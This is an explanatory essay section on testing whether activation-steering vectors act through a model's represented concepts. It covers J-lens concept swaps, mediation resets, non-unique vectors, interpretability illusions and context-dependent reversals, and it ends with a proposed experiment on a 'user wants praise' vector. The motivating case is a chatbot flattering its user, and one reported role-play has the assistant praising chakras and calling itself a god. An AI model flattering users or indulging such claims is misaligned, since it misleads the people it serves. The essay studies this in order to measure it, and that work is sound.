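Most of the experiments on users' wishes and beliefs scored the behaviour that the vector's label describes. Controls like Kwon's random vectors can't rule out a word preference or an instruction to give praise. Projecting praise words out of the vector can't rule these out either, because later layers can put the words back.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, show that a changed answer is weak evidence that steering acted through represented meaning. After "The key", a model normally writes "is". To make it write "are", they push the model's internal state in the direction that most increases the logit of "are" relative to "is". At the last layer, that direction is the unembedding row for "are" minus the row for "is", so it contains nothing about grammatical number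 beyond those two words. Yet on two collections of grammar tests, the method was more reliable than earlier ones at changing the intended property without changing others.

A better test measures an output that follows from the concept but doesn't name it. For example, if a researcher replaces a model's representation of France with one of China, its answer to a question about the country's capital should change from Paris to Beijing.

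### Swapping a concept and checking what follows

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran this test on Anthropic's Claude models. To find a direction for each word, they estimated a matrix $J$ for each layer, averaged over a thousand texts, which gives the effect of a small change in that layer's residual stream on the final stream at the same and later positions. The row of $W_U J$ for "France" is the direction that raises the logit of "France" most efficiently on average, through direct and indirect paths combined. They call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

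To swap France for China, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$ and calculated how much of each the stream contained, $c = V^{+}h$. They then exchanged the two amounts:

$$h' = h + V\left(c_{\text{swapped}} - c\right).$$

If the stream contained 3 units of France and 0.5 of China, it now contains 0.5 of France and 3 of China. Everything at right angles to the two directions stays the same.

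By construction, these directions favor particular words. Yet the same swap from France to China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to those of China. If the swap had only promoted the word "China", the model would have given "China" as the capital of France. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 combinations of swap and question across countries, months, animals and number words. The answer that fitted the new concept became the most probable in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

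In another experiment, the prompt implied the concept without naming it. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the right new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A lexical explanation can still account for some of this. The direction for China might make "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia" all slightly more likely, and the word that fits the question would then come out on top. To check whether the concept's direction already contained the answer, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, such as 8 for 6, at different depths. If the concept swap worked through an answer contained in the direction, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The concept swap took effect about 17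 percent earlier, so the model seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer.

The test is stricter when the question requires a further operation. In eleven passages, the model had to count the characters in a line. When the researchers replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties, a model's answer changed from "46" to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from "F" to "S".

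A represented concept need not control every behaviour that involves it. When researchers swapped a model's representation of Spanish for French while it answered questions about a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Steering could also change what a chatbot says about its user without changing the feedback it gives them, so researchers have to measure both.

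### Concepts longer than one word

The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so it doesn't cover most descriptions of what a user wants. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extended the swap to phrases. They asked the model to remember a concept, such as "black hole", and then gave it a fixed sentence about Paris. They averaged the activations on that sentence and subtracted the usual activation for each position. Because the sentence is the same for every concept, any difference in the activations must come from the phrase.

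Their test used 1,200 pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to infer "black hole" to answer "event horizon", but neither phrase appears in the prompt. The other prompt in the pair asks the same kind of question about another concept. The researchers ran one prompt, removed the direction for its concept, added the direction for the partner's concept, and checked whether the partner's answer entered the model's ten most probable answers. They took the strength from the partner's activations, so they couldn't choose a strength that happened to work.

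| Model | Full swap | Full swap, and original answer left the top ten | Only added the new concept | Only removed the old concept | Added a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5% | 38.2% | 39.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.0% | 44.2% | 40.9% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 48.6% | 41.9% | 42.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27.6% | 15.7% | 20.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
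| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.2% | 59.0% | 58.0% | 5.4% | 1.7% |

With a second way of calculating the directions, the full swap succeeded in 30.6% to 60.9% of trials. Disruption can't explain these results, because a random direction of matching strength rarely brought in the partner's answer. Removing the old concept didn't bring in the partner's answer either, but it pushed the original answer out of the top ten in more than half of the trials, so the unsteered models were evidently using something along the old concept's direction.

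The evidence is less direct than for France and China. Reaching the top ten is easier than ranking first, and each pair used only one kind of question, so a direction that made many words associated with the new concept more likely could do well.

How the vector was built also made a large difference. Gong and colleagues compared their directions with ones built from 200 text openings that lead naturally to the concept's name, with a method close to difference of means. When the candidates included the right concept, it ranked in the top ten for 67.5% to 80.8% of prompts with these comparison directions. But swapping with them produced the partner's answer in only 6.7% to 27.9% of trials.

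### Holding the goal state at its unsteered value

Even if every consequence changes as expected, the vector might act on each of them separately. A mediation test checks whether the effect depends on the supposed goal state. The researcher steers at one layer, resets that state at later layers to the value it has without steering, and measures how much of the effect remains.

Suppose the unit vector $p$ is the direction for "the user wants praise" at a later layer $m$. The reset is

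$$h'_m = h_m^{\text{steered}} + \left(p \cdot h_m^{\text{unsteered}} - p \cdot h_m^{\text{steered}}\right)p.$$

If steering raises warmth from 4 to 8 and the reset brings it down to 5, the state accounts for three of the four added points. The two runs need to process the same text, or the reset would copy a value from a different sentence. To ensure this, the researcher can run the unsteered model on the steered reply so far before generating each new token.

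Gurnee and colleagues used this test on 90 prompts with an unstated concept. They built a vector for each concept from averages and split it into a part made up of J-lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials, although it accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when they held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their unsteered values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore came from later layers rebuilding the concept along the J-lens directions.

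If the effect survives the reset, the vector may work by favouring certain words or acting as an instruction, without needing the goal state. Or the model may represent the goal in more directions than the researcher reset, or have used it at an earlier layer. To tell these apart, the researcher can reset more directions, found with different example texts, and begin at earlier layers. If the effect still survives, the goal state becomes a less plausible explanation.

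A disappearing effect can also mislead. If $p$ points the same way as $v$, the reset removes the steering vector from the stream, so the effect would disappear even if the vector only promoted "wonderful". Gurnee and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the part they added excluded the J-lens directions they held fixed. With a praise vector, the researcher should also reset an unrelated direction that has the same cosine with $v$. Both resets remove the same amount of the original vector, so only the difference between their effects is evidence about the goal state.

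Some researchers skip the reset and only check that a probe's reading moves after steering. This is weak evidence when the probe and the vector come from the same contrast. As in the dose-response plots of probe scores, each unit of dose changes the reading at the steered layer by $w \cdot v$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. With a shared contrast, $w \cdot v$ equals the gap between the probe's average scores on the two sets of texts, so the reading of any probe that separates the sets on average must move in the expected direction. Probes at later layers also receive $v$ directly.

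As in Kwon's experiment, a probe that predicts well may not give a useful steering direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the type of the next event in a story. The probes did slightly better in Gemma 4 31B than in OLMo 3.1 32B. But when the researchers used the probe's direction to steer stories towards or away from social events, only OLMo's stories changed as intended both ways.

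### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour can't identify a unique steering vector, however many prompts a researcher tests. For a small dose, the logits change by $\alpha J v$, where $J$ now describes the effect of the steered layer on the logits for one prompt. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output. Any multiple of $v_0$ works as well, which gives infinitely many vectors with one effect.

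The algebra is correct, but it requires a $v_0$ with no effect on any logit. At the last layer of Llama 2 7B, the only such vectors are those that the final normalisation cancels. At earlier layers, the same $v_0$ would have to work for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead point out that activations vary mainly in about 60 to 140 dimensions. This doesn't show that the logits ignore the other dimensions, and the two researchers acknowledge that they didn't check this connection directly.

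Their experiments support a weaker claim. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, including formality and politeness, then added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. The trait scores changed by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But the random vectors had length one, regardless of the steering vector's length. If a steering vector is ten units long, adding one unit at right angles turns it by less than 6 degrees, so similar scores are unsurprising.

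When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added vector as long as the steering vector, it changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering had. So they were not interchangeable, even if classifiers for formality or politeness would give similar scores to the text the vectors produced. In a test on different kinds of prompt, some trait scores also differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

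Like Braun's nearly perpendicular vectors, these results count against treating a successful praise vector as *the* direction for the user's wish. They are less of a problem for the claim that steering changes the model's representation of that wish, because a component that has no effect on any output can't make that claim false. A more serious alternative is that the vector makes the assistant cheerful instead. In that case, the model should answer questions about the user differently than if its representation of the wish had changed, so measuring more consequences can distinguish the two explanations.

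### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can also produce the right behaviour by a route that the unsteered model never takes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

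Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

Suppose the network is processing $x = 1$, and a researcher copies in the activations for $x = 5$, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the third unit still holds 1. The intervention took the difference between the inputs from the first unit and moved it into the second, which is normally inactive.

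Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and John gave something to someone, and should answer "Mary". The researchers trained a direction for the order of the names, first among the hidden units of one MLP and then in the residual stream.

| What they copied from a prompt with the names reversed | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name | Answers changed |
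|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues found that copying the whole MLP activation didn't help change the model's answer, but copying one direction within it reduced the model's preference for the original answer by almost half. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and they consider interventions there less prone to this problem.

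In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that a model's activations will naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next step, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. When they removed the disconnected part of the third unit's own direction in the three-unit network, the output rose only from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so even the unit that carries the signal would count as illusory by that test.

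That calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of copying along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because both shortened directions point along the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. So the test can't distinguish the faithful direction from the misleading one in this network. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units exchanges the roles of the two directions.

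Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on the experiments. They regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and they criticise a related experiment on facts for training each direction on a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. The two groups agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues' own directions changed 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Geiger later co-authored the ICLR 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

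Steering can activate a dormant direction more easily than copying can, because it doesn't need a disconnected unit to supply the difference. Adding 2 to the second unit of the toy network raises the output by 4. A difference-of-means vector would avoid that unit, because the unit's average is zero in both sets of texts. Nothing keeps a trained vector, such as one made with Holmov and colleagues' matrix, from using it. Even a difference-of-means vector may activate unused pathways at a large dose, or at tokens where the model doesn't normally carry that information.

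A useful check is to remove the supposed state without adding anything. Removing a direction the model normally uses should change its behaviour, as Gong and colleagues found, whereas a dormant direction leaves nothing to remove. Gurnee and colleagues also found that swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present, which suggests that the successful swaps acted on something the model was already using.

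### One vector with opposite effects

The label might also be correct in one conversation and wrong in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Google DeepMind, January 2026). They used general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to find a direction that predicted whether the model was about to answer "Yes". They then steered along it while the model answered questions about chakras.

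Steering made the model more likely to say "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. The same vector made "Yes" less likely after a long role-play in which the assistant had praised the power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. The reversal didn't occur in another test, where the model answered questions about its consciousness before and after a conversation on that subject.

A direct word boost poorly explains the reversal. Apart from the final normalisation, a fixed vector directly changes the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" by the same amount in every context. The later layers' response to the vector can vary with context, because their derivatives depend on everything the model has read. In the earlier notation, $M$ changes with the conversation while $v$ stays the same.

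This is a problem for any fixed label, such as "yes", "true" or "the user wants praise", because the label is accurate only if later layers always use the vector in the same way. A researcher who tested only empty prompts would have missed the reversal. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model reorganises its representations to fit the role it is playing, but they found the steering reversal in only one of two conversations and say the mechanism is unknown.

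### An experiment on the user who wants praise

One experiment on the praise vector can combine these tests. The researcher divides the praise-seeking and criticism-seeking messages into two groups with different wordings, then derives the steering vector from one group and the direction $p$ for the user's wish from the other. The researcher adds the vector at a middle layer, only on the tokens of the user's message, so it can affect the words of the reply only indirectly.

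The researcher then asks for feedback on the essay and, in separate runs, asks the steered model, "If a reviewer tore this essay apart, would the user be grateful or upset?" The expected answer for a user who wants praise is "upset", whereas a vector that merely promotes praise words should push the model towards the favourable word, "grateful". Asking the same question about another person, such as a classmate who has also written an essay, checks whether the change is specific to the user.

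| Measure | The user wants praise | An instruction to praise the essay | A more cheerful assistant | A preference for praise words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the essay | Warmer | Warmer | Warmer | Warmer |
| How the user would take a harsh review | More often "upset" | Little change | More often "grateful" | More often "grateful" |
| How the classmate would take one | Little change | Little change | More often "grateful" | More often "grateful" |
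| Feedback after resetting the user's wish | Much less warm | Still warm | Still warm | Still warm |

The researcher should reverse the order of "grateful" and "upset" in half of the questions and include a version with yes-or-no answers. Vectors built the same way for a cheerful assistant and for an instruction to give praise would show whether the questions separate these explanations. If the instruction vector also makes "upset" more common, that answer can't count as evidence for a represented wish.

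For the mediation test, suppose steering raises warmth from 4 to 8. If resetting the wish along $p$ lowers warmth to 5, while resetting an unrelated direction with the same cosine to the steering vector lowers it only to 7.5, then most of the added warmth depends on something specific to $p$. If both resets lower warmth to 5, the experiment shows only that removing part of the steering vector weakens its effect.

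The researcher also needs to know whether the model uses this state when it isn't steered. For messages from people who want praise, the researcher resets $p$ to its average for users with no stated preference, without adding the steering vector. If the model uses the state, its feedback should become less warm. If the feedback doesn't change this way, the steering effect may come from a pathway the model doesn't use in ordinary conversations.

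According to Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting models' internals, J-lens swaps in smaller models are easy to overdo and work better across fewer layers. The researcher can choose the layers and steering strength using a different concept, such as the user's native language, and then keep them fixed for the praise experiment. Finally, the researcher repeats every test after a long friendly conversation, a long argument and a role-play, because a vector that makes "upset" more common in a first message might make it less common twenty turns later.
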